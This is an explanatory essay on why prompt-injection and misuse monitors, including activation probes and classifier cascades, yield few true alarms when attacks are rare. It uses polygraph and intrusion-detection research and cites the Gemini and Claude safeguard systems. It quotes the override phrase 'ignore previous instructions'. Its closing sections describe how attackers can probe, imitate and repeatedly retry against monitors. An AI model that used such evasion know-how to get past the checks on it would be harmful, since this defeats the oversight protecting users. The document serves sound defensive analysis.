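A monitor with a 95% detection rate flags 95 of every 100 attacks, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, can be much lower. Precision depends on how many harmless inputs the monitor processes for every attack, and when attacks are rare it can fall below 1% even for a good detector. Psychologists and computer security researchers had analyzed this problem long before anyone built an activation monitor.

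### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research supports, and gave the expected results at two thresholds. The rates in the table follow from the Council's counts.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
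|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 8/1,606 = 0.5% | 2/41 = 4.9% |
| Correct results overall | 84.0% | 99.5% |

At the low threshold, about one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. At the high threshold, about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each extra spy.

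The high threshold gives the right result for 99.5% of employees, but passing everyone without a test would be right for 99.9%. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this comparison a standard for psychological tests, arguing that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The polygraph fails that standard at both thresholds. But the standard counts a missed spy and a wrongly suspected employee as equally bad. An agency that considered a missed spy at least 20 times worse would prefer the high threshold to no test.

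According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen were responding to a common mistake among their colleagues, who confused the probability that a person with a given diagnosis shows a certain sign with the probability that a person who shows the sign has the diagnosis. It is the same mistake to assume that 95% of a detector's alarms are real injections because it catches 95% of injections.

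### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N inputs, bN are attacks, and the monitor flags d × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives

precision = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For the polygraph at the high threshold, it gives 0.001 × 0.2 / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0039), or 4.9%, as in the table.

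The same relationship is easier to use as a ratio:

real alarms / false alarms = [b / (1 − b)] × [d / f]

The first bracket depends only on the traffic and the second only on the monitor. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate f must be about as small as b × d for half the alarms to be real. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, f has to be about one in 10,000 too.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software detects every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers the precision only to 58%, but raising the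 false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to avoid false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how well such software performs.

Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real and thought even that might be too lenient. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, a few detectors came close to the false-positive rate needed to meet his target, but several others had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

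The base rate in this example was a guess, as Axelsson acknowledged. For prompt injection, researchers have begun to measure it.

### How common injections are on web pages and in résumés

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Many of the other matches came from tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection.

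This figure is a lower bound on explicit injections in text. A phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and instructions inside images. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login and any injections that a site shows only to AI agents. However, an agent that receives only a page's text would not read the 5,408 confirmed injections that were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with the page.

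Many of these injections are also fairly harmless. Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two smaller sources and sorted the resulting 15,387 injections by purpose. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Others were meant to stop AI systems from copying a site's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions. A company worried mainly about data theft therefore faces a much lower base rate on the public web than 8 pages per million.

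Injections look far more common in job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening software.

However, more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instruction. Zhang and colleagues count these as injections, but a monitor trained to recognise instructions is unlikely to react to a list of skills. The shares they give for their two collections imply that only about 140 résumés, or about 7 in 10,000 of all the résumés, contained an instruction, such as one to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

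Kale and Vishwanath assumed a 1% attack rate, which they note is higher than the estimate for web pages and close to the one for résumés. If only instructions count as attacks, 1% is about 14 times the rate in résumés.

### One monitor at four base rates

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless inputs. The table shows how it would perform on a million tool outputs at four injection rates: the one Kale and Vishwanath assumed, the two measured ones, and 1 in 10,000.

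| Base rate | Attacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (assumed by Kale and Vishwanath) | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 7 in 10,000 (résumés with hidden instructions) | 700 | 665 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 (web pages) | 8 | 7.6 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because nearly all inputs are harmless in every row, while the number of real alarms falls with the number of attacks. In the third row, raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

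Even at 0.9% precision, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.9%, which may justify a second check but hardly justifies blocking the email. The absence of an alarm changes the probability much less in absolute terms. In the third row, the monitor leaves about 990,000 outputs unflagged, and five of them contain attacks. This means 99.9995% of unflagged outputs are harmless, but that figure is high mainly because 99.99% of all outputs are harmless.

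Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they ran three general-purpose, text-based injection detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100, but its precision was only 0.9% because it also flagged well over 9,000 harmless résumés. Picking résumés at random would have given a precision of 1%, so its alarms were no better than chance. The other two detectors raised only 12 and 11 alarms, of which 7 and 5 were correct, so each missed more than 90 of the 100. Most of the hidden text contained no instructions, so these detection rates are a poor guide to how the detectors, or a probe, would do on explicit injections.

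A detector can have a very low false-positive rate if it looks for something specific enough. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues covered 1.2 billion pages and matched about 10,700 that had no confirmed injection, a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 100,000. Nearly half the pages it matched contained a real injection, even though injections were rare. But nobody knows what share of all injections the search found, and an attacker can evade it by using different words.

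### Why the base rate varies and who controls it

The base rate depends on who can write to a source and what they stand to gain. A job applicant has an obvious reason to influence the software that reads a résumé. A file that only trusted colleagues can edit should contain far fewer attacks than a public support inbox. On the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, and higher rates on job and shopping sites than on bank and airline sites.

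The 9,676 pages containing injections were also concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the search, an average of 34 pages each. An agent that repeatedly visits one of those hosts might encounter injections every day, while most other agents would rarely or never encounter one. The average of 8 per million may therefore apply to very few agents.

Rates also change over time. In the larger of the two résumé collections, the share with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections in archives of the public web increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects further growth because more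 capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

An attacker can also change the injection rate for a target overnight. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless emails a month and uses the monitor from the table, which falsely flags about 100 of them. If an attacker sends 500 emails with injections, the monitor flags 475 of those, and 83% of that month's alarms are real. If the attacker sends a single carefully written email, at most one of about 101 alarms is real. Precision is therefore lowest against a targeted attack, which may also be the most damaging kind.

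The false-positive rate also varies by source, so a company cannot simply combine its own base rate with someone else's false-positive rate. Kale and Vishwanath projected how many alarms their probes would raise in new applications if a quarter of the harmless outputs contained an instruction meant for people. With the threshold set on the training applications, the standard probe would go from 60,000 to 131,000 alarms per million outputs, and the probe trained with matched negatives would go from 37,000 to 65,000.

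### False alarms over a whole task

A user sees the false alarms from a whole task, in which an agent may read many tool outputs. If each harmless output has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 outputs is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For a research task with 200 outputs, it is about 87%. To keep the chance below 1% over 50 outputs, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per output.

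Outputs within a task are often similar, so they aren't independent. If an agent reads 50 messages from the same mailing list, each with the same footer, the monitor may flag nearly all of them or none. This makes it less likely that a task has any false alarm. In the extreme case of 50 identical messages, the chance would be 1% instead of 39%, but an affected task would have 50 false alarms, and anyone using that mailing list would get one on every message.

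### How much harmless data a low rate requires

Even 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm only put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at about 0.01%. For n independent inputs, the upper limit p at 95% confidence is the rate that would give such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A single false alarm in 30,000 inputs would raise the limit from 0.01% to about 0.016%.

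| Harmless inputs without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Lowest precision at 1 attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

The last column assumes that the monitor detects 95% of attacks. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, even a perfect result on 30,000 inputs guarantees only that about half the alarms will be real. At the rate measured for web pages, it guarantees only that 7% will be.

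The same calculation shows how uncertain the résumé figures are. To look for missed cases, Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both methods had classed as harmless, and found no hidden text. Up to 3% of those résumés, or about 1,800, could still contain it. The two methods together found only about 720 real cases, so the true share of résumés with hidden text in the collection could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

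A developer also has to make sure that the test inputs are harmless. If a company takes 30,000 emails from its own traffic and one in 10,000 is an attack, the sample will contain about three attacks. Someone has to examine every alarm to avoid counting those attacks as false alarms.

A threshold set on an unrepresentative sample can produce far more false alarms than expected, even when the sample comes from the same application. Kale and Vishwanath chose thresholds that flagged 1% of the normal outputs from half of an application's tasks, then measured the false alarm rate on the other half. Most of the results for their standard and improved probes were between 0% and 3%. But on Gemma-4-31B, in familiar applications, the improved probe flagged 16% of the normal outputs. At that rate, a million normal outputs would produce 160,000 false alarms instead of the expected 10,000.

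Axelsson suspected a related problem in the largest test of intrusion detectors at the time. The detectors caught far fewer new attacks than familiar ones, but their false-positive rates hardly changed. Axelsson thought the false-positive rates might have stayed steady because the organisers had introduced new attacks without changing the harmless background traffic. A test of an injection monitor would have the same flaw if it used new attacks but took its harmless emails from the same mailbox as the training data.

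### Why AUROC hides the problem

The AUROC compares one random attack with one random harmless input, so it is the same whether attacks make up half of the traffic or one part in a million. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody could use. Both columns in the table of spies describe the same polygraph, with an accuracy index of 0.90.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. When attacks are rare, only the far left of the curve matters. The part with false-positive rates below 0.1% is 0.001 wide, so it adds at most 0.001 to the AUROC, whether the monitor catches every attack in that range or none.

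Two hypothetical monitors, each with an AUROC of 0.99, show how much this can matter. Monitor A scores every attack above 99% of harmless inputs, but it scores the remaining 1%, perhaps emails full of urgent requests, above every attack. Monitor B scores 98% of attacks above every harmless input and ranks the other 2% randomly among the harmless inputs, so its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

In a million tool outputs with 100 attacks, monitor B can catch 98 of them with no false alarms. Monitor A can't catch any until its threshold is low enough to flag the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision can't exceed about 1%.

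To compare monitors for traffic like this, a developer needs their detection rates at a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Many test sets are too small to measure this. Gupta and Tembey's comparison of five detectors used 1,000 harmless texts, so a single false alarm would be a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

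## What should an alarm trigger, and can a second check absorb the false ones?

Suppose one tool output in 10,000 contains an attack. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless outputs would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million outputs, or about 105 for each attack it catches. Such a monitor can still be useful if the software's response to a false alarm causes little disruption.

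### Five responses to an alarm

The software can log the alarm, warn the agent, send the output to a second check, ask the user, or block the output.

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 10,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | A misleading entry | Little, unless analysts read every entry |
| Warn the agent | The agent may be too cautious with a legitimate task | Some unfinished tasks |
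| Second check | Some computation and about a second of delay | Just under three hours of checking |
| Ask the user | An interruption, with a question the user may be unable to answer | 10,000 interruptions |
| Block | The agent loses a harmless email or page | 10,000 lost outputs and some failed tasks |

Logging an alarm helps a security team trace an attack afterwards but doesn't stop it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a warning, which leaves the decision to the agent. When Dong and colleagues inserted their warning at every turn, the agent they tested completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. Asking the user soon becomes tiresome, because a task with 50 tool outputs could have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

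A response is worth its cost if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the precision, B is the harm that the response prevents when the attack is real, and C is the harm it causes when the alarm is false. In this example p is 0.9%, so B has to be more than 105 times C. A second check that takes one second easily meets this condition. If blocking a harmless email wastes ten minutes of someone's work, blocking is justified only if it prevents harm worth more than 17 hours of work. A leaked contract could do far more harm than that, but many of the injections on the public web only make a model produce nonsense.

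A developer can also lower C by blocking less. The software might let the agent finish its summary but hold any attempt to send a file until someone approves it.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, the monitor scores every output and the second check reads only those that the monitor flags. If the software acts only when both raise an alarm, the overall rates are

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

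false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The monitor flags a share d₁ of attacks and a share f₁ of harmless outputs. The second check then confirms a share d₂ of the flagged attacks and wrongly confirms a share f₂ of the flagged harmless outputs.

Suppose the second check, tested alone on ordinary outputs, also catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless outputs. The combined error rates depend on whether the check and the monitor make mistakes on the same outputs. The table again assumes a million outputs with 100 attacks.

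| Overlap between the two sets of errors | f₂ | Attacks caught | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Partial, for false alarms only | 30% | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| Complete | 100% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

With complete overlap, the second check confirms every false alarm, so it adds nothing. It also misses only the attacks the monitor already missed, which is why the last row has the highest detection rate.

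The two detectors will probably share some false positives. An email that tells colleagues to disregard the previous version and send the contract to the legal department could look like an injection to both. The harmless outputs that reach the second check are the ones most like attacks, so its false-positive rate on ordinary emails underestimates f₂. A developer has to measure f₂ on harmless outputs that the monitor has flagged.

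A second check also makes a lower threshold practical. If the monitor caught 99% of attacks and falsely flagged 5% of harmless outputs, the cascade would catch 94 attacks instead of 90. But it would need five times as many second checks and leave about 500 false alarms instead of 100, even if the two checks' false alarms overlapped only by chance.

A second check cannot catch an attack that the monitor missed. Kale and Vishwanath assume that their second check catches every attack it receives, so their detection rates are upper limits for a complete system. Their improved probe flagged 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications, using a threshold set on the training applications. If the second check caught 95% of those, the whole system would stop about 90%.

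### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests can closely resemble legitimate ones, such as a question about how a past breach worked. Because attacks are rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

Their early probes failed on long inputs. They tested the probes on harmful requests placed in prompts padded with code from public repositories; comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. They had trained both probes only on short prompts.

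Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (50 × 8 − 50)/100 = 3.5, so a probe with a threshold of zero detects the attack. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (50 × 8 − 950)/1,000 = −0.55, and the probe misses it.

Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score anywhere in the prompt, and adds these values. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but every extra token is another chance for a misleadingly high score. One version caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

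The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over a sliding window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that performed about as well overall. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

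The system combines the selected probe with a language model, using two thresholds. It allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the system can flag an input on the probe's score alone, the upper threshold has to be high enough to keep false alarms very rare.

On a weighted measure of error, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. Consulting Flash on about 8% of inputs made the error lower than either had alone. Consulting it more often made the results worse, so Flash must have been wrong about some inputs that the probe had classified correctly.

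Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If inputs were equally long, running Flash on 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different thresholds. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the results are better evidence that a cascade can match a language model cheaply than that it is more accurate.

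### Anthropic's cascade for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the reply. The system then adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's.

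Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the verdicts don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate can't have been much higher than 0.05%, but nobody had labelled the traffic, so the exact rate is unknown.

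The figures also suggest that the two stages tend to flag the same exchanges. An earlier Anthropic system, with one text classifier and no probe, refused 0.038% of all traffic. If a classifier like that flagged exchanges independently of the probe, it would refuse about 21 of the 55,000 escalated exchanges, compared with the 500 actually refused. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, the final score includes the probe's, and some of the 500 may be real misuse. The cascade worked well despite the apparent overlap.

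The probe reduced cost more than it reduced refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. A later cascade without a probe had already reached a refusal rate of 0.036%, slightly below the 0.05% of the version with one.

The first stage of that cascade was a small language model, which used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so replacing the small model with a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055, an eightfold saving. Cunningham and colleagues also report a fortyfold saving over an earlier single classifier, but part of that came from newer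 models and better engineering.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and the text classifiers made different mistakes, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. They chose the weights for this average on the test data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. The experiment shows that the two detectors miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise different false alarms, because it used only attempted attacks.

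### What carries over to prompt injection

Both systems monitor for harmful requests from users, not injections. Injection monitors can reduce compute in the same way, because the reduction depends only on a lightweight probe and a low rate of escalation. A long web page can also dilute the signal from one malicious sentence. Many injection probes use only the last token, so length may affect them differently, and developers need to test that effect separately.

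The rates of 5.5% and 0.05% are a poor guide to how an injection monitor would perform, because office email is full of instructions, while few ordinary chats resemble requests for help with weapons. Both papers also used language models that their developers have since replaced, so a current model might do better as a second check.

If the second check is a language model that reads the suspicious email, the attacker can write instructions for that model too. But a second check can also examine the user's request and the action the agent proposes. Jia and colleagues found that language models separated attackers' tool calls from legitimate ones very well. A check on the action uses information that was not available when the email arrived, so it should repeat fewer of the monitor's mistakes than another reading of the email would.

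### Limits on the polygraph

Lawmakers and courts faced a similar choice about whether a weak test, the polygraph, may start an inquiry without deciding its outcome. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally stops employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants. It exempts government employers and some private ones, including those investigating a theft.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions*, an employer covered by an exemption can't dismiss or discipline an employee because of a polygraph chart without additional supporting evidence. Before taking action, the employer must also interview the employee again about the result and hand over the questions and charts. A comparable safeguard for a monitor would be to show the user the text that set off the alarm.

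The additional evidence doesn't have to be new or independent of the test. *Restrictions on use of exemptions*, a section of the Act, lets the employer reuse the evidence that justified the test, such as access to the missing property and grounds for suspicion. Anything the employee admits before, during or after the examination also counts. An examiner who believes a chart shows guilt may press harder for an admission, so a false alarm can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it.

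The US Supreme Court considered a stricter rule in 1998. Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant, gave a urine sample that tested positive for methamphetamine. Before the result came back, he took a polygraph test, and the examiner saw no deception when he denied using drugs. Scheffer could not use the polygraph result at his trial because a military rule barred all such evidence. The Court upheld the rule. Thomas (1998), in *United States v. Scheffer*, wrote that there was no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable.

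The government used polygraphs widely, and Scheffer argued that it must therefore consider them reliable. Thomas replied that uses such as personnel screening have less severe consequences than evidence at a criminal trial. His reasoning is similar to requiring higher precision when a false alarm does more harm. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the outcome, saw "much inconsistency" in the government's position, because the government relied on the same tests for vital security decisions.

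The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had to revise its polygraph screening programme after the National Research Council's review. In 2003 it proposed keeping the programme, and most of the comments it received were critical. A new proposal in 2005 would have cut the number of people subject to mandatory tests from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2006).

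The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and ended general polygraph screening of employees when there was no specific cause to test them. Officials now first review an employee's security file and other records, and require a polygraph test if these point to unresolved foreign connections. The department kept some other tests, including random ones meant to deter leaks. *Limits on use of polygraph examination results*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the department from taking action against an employee solely because of a polygraph result.

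Reviewing records before giving a polygraph raises the base rate of spies among the people tested. In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees and 10 spies, suppose a review singles out 100 people, including five of the spies. A polygraph with the council's low threshold would flag about four spies and 15 loyal employees, for a precision of 21%, compared with 0.5% when everyone is tested. But the other five spies would never take the test. A developer could make the same tradeoff by running the monitor only on content that strangers can write, or by acting on its alarms only when the agent is about to do something risky.

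### When reviewers defer to the alarm

These limits work only if the reviewer judges the case independently. In Scheffer's case, Thomas and three other justices feared that an "aura of infallibility" around polygraph evidence could lead jurors to abandon their own judgement. The other five rejected this argument. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions, and he quoted an appeals court that saw "a lack of evidence that juries are unduly swayed".

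The same disagreement can arise when a person or a language model reviews a monitor's alarms. Suppose a reviewer finds signs in a flagged email that, among flagged emails, are ten times as common in attacks as in harmless ones. A reviewer who knows that only 0.9% of alarms are real should put the probability of an attack at about 9%. One who assumes that half of them are real would put it at 91% and probably block the email. If many reviewers made this mistake, f₂ would rise and the cascade would lose much of its benefit. People who see 105 false alarms for each real one may also make the opposite mistake and start to dismiss every alarm.

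A system can be designed to defer partly to the probe. In Anthropic's system, if the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.3. With a threshold of zero, the system would refuse the exchange even though the classifier's score was equally strong in the other direction. Combining the scores makes sense if the probe captures information that the classifier lacks, but it means that the probe influences the final decision as well as triggering the second check.

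Developers can measure unintended deference to the alarm by giving reviewers a mixture of flagged and unflagged outputs, attaching an alarm to some of them at random, and checking whether the alarm changes the verdict on the same text. If it does, they can hide the alarm from reviewers.

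## What happens when attackers prepare for the monitor?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Real attackers may learn that a monitor exists and change their text to get past it. Polygraph researchers call this kind of preparation a countermeasure, and they have run experiments on it since at least the early 1960s.

### Trained and untrained examinees

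Much of this research comes from Charles Honts, a psychologist and polygraph examiner who co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis defending the polygraph. *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures* (Honts and Hodes, 1983) describes two experiments in which students took a polygraph test about a stolen exam paper. In the first, 24 of the 48 students received up to 15 minutes of training in beating the test, but the training did not significantly change the verdicts.

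The second experiment had 57 students in three equal groups: innocent, guilty without training, and guilty with up to 30 minutes of training and a practice test. The examiner judged 5 of the 19 trained students truthful and 7 deceptive, and reached no verdict on the other 7. No untrained guilty student passed. Honts and Hodes put the success rate at 42%, excluding the inconclusive tests. With those tests included, it was 26%.

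A larger experiment found a stronger effect. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general public and trained 80 of the 100 who were guilty in either mental or physical countermeasures. About half of the trained people beat the test with either kind. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports a 40-person experiment in which training also made the concealed information test less accurate.

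Information about a polygraph test seems to affect its accuracy much less than training does. Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, divided 72 men into three groups. One group received no information, one received a detailed account of the test and of ways to beat it, and one received that account plus two practice tests. The verdicts were 95% correct in the first two groups and 71% correct in the third, though the practice mainly made innocent men harder to clear. Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, gave some participants a book on the test for a week and found no significant effect. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

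Many people try to influence the result of a polygraph test without being told to. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) found that 90% of guilty participants and 46% of innocent ones had tried countermeasures. These attempts made no difference to the guilty participants' scores. Innocent participants who tried countermeasures averaged −3.9, on a scale where negative scores suggest deception, while those who did not averaged 4.6. The participants chose whether to try them, so anxiety could explain both the attempts and the low scores.

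The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that people can learn some effective polygraph countermeasures fairly easily. It also noted that every study had used mock crimes and that most of the supporting evidence came from Honts and his collaborators. It found no research on highly motivated people with extensive training, who worry security agencies most.

### The examiners' reply

Polygraph examiners have long said that an experienced examiner will notice countermeasures. In the second 1983 experiment, the examiner knew which countermeasures to expect and how many students would use them. After watching the students and glancing at the charts, the examiner suspected 10 of the 19 trained students and 12 of the 38 others. After studying the charts at length, the examiner again suspected 10 trained students, but only 7 of the others.

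Honts and Hodes called both results no better than chance. That seems too harsh on the second, because a gap of 53% to 18% would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. But the examiner suspected only one of the five students who beat the test, and those were the most important ones to catch. In the first experiment, two examiners judged the same charts, and they agreed on who had used countermeasures hardly more often than they would have by chance.

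Three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school did no better in the 2001 study. Their ratings barely correlated with what participants reported doing. Of their 44 firm judgements that someone had used countermeasures, 21 were about innocent people, which is about the share that random guessing would give.

Better instruments help detect some countermeasures. In *Improving the Detection of Physical Countermeasures With Chair Sensors* (Ogilvie and Dutton, 2008), five examiners scored 68 cases with and without data from movement sensors in the chair. The sensors significantly improved detection of physical countermeasures and did not make the examiners more suspicious of people who had used none. They can't detect mental countermeasures, which worked as well as physical ones in the 1994 experiment.

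Even if developers could accurately detect attempts to evade the monitor, they would still have to decide how to respond. The National Research Council pointed out that spies are so rare that nearly everyone who uses countermeasures in employee polygraph screening will be innocent of spying, so using countermeasures is weak evidence of being a spy. Developers could make a similar mistake by treating odd-looking text as proof of an attempt to evade the monitor. They should measure how often harmless text looks odd in the same way.

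### How much the attacker can see

Published tests, including *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), have found that attackers with full knowledge of a probe can defeat it. But Zou and colleagues optimised injections to evade PIShield and report that it still missed few of them on four benchmarks. They suggest that evading the detector conflicts with controlling the agent, since text that the detector no longer classifies as an instruction may no longer work on the agent. Their result could also mean that the attack was weak, and a detector's own developers have little incentive to find the strongest attack.

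Few real attackers have full knowledge. What they can learn depends on where they can practise, which also determines what the defender can see.

| Attacker's access | Where the attacker can practise | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, public probe | On a private computer, without limit | Only the finished attack |
| Public model, private probe | On a private computer, against an imitation of the probe | Only the finished attack, which may fail if the imitation is poor |
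| Closed model, private probe, an account with the product | In the product itself | Every attempt, if the provider keeps records |
| Closed model, private probe, no account | Only on real targets | Every attempt |

In the last row, the attacker gets very little feedback. If an email has no effect, the attacker can't tell whether the monitor caught it, the agent ignored it, or the agent never read it. This lack of feedback is the main benefit of a private probe on a closed model. A business loses part of that benefit if it runs PIShield on a small public model beside a closed agent, because attackers can download the model whose activations the detector uses.

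The benefit is also smaller for products that anyone can buy, because an attacker can open an account, send it test emails and watch what the agent does. Showing users the text that set off an alarm helps honest users correct mistakes, but it also lets the attacker see whether the monitor flagged each draft. Hiding the exact score limits what the attacker learns from each attempt.

Developers can't rely on secrecy alone to protect the monitor. The probe may leak, or an attacker may train a close enough imitation on public data. Developers should therefore know how the monitor performs against an attacker who has a complete copy, even if such an attacker is unlikely.

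### Fifteen attempts

A monitor that catches 95% of attacks gives each attack a 5% chance of evasion. If an attacker makes n attempts and each has an independent chance p, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 15, this is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. After 100 attempts it is 99.4%.

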